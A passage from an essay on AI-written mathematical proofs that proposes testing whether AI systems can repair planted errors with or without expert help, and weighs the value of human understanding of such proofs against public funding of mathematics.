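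A similar experiment could test whether AI can repair results that nobody understands. Researchers could plant errors, including wrong definitions and faulty steps, in large AI-written proofs and programs. They could then compare how well AI systems repair the errors alone and with help from people who have studied the material. If the help made no difference, even with kinds of errors that were new to the systems, there would be less reason to keep experts for each important result.

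If mathematicians and AI systems reduce the Riemann proof to a few hundred readable pages within several years, those who recommended waiting will have been right about this case. If its length hardly changes despite serious effort, Weinberger's suggestion will become more plausible for mathematics. Records of how many hours teams spend on each explanation would show whether that time is falling as fast as the argument for waiting assumes.

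No experiment can settle how much understanding is worth for its own sake. Guillen thinks mathematics is valuable mainly for the understanding people gain from it, and Cohn says that understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful. Someone who cares only about a theorem's uses may reasonably disagree. Braverman wants each camp to make its case and the mathematical community to decide how to combine their views. But the public funds much of mathematics, so taxpayers also have a say in how much understanding to pay for.
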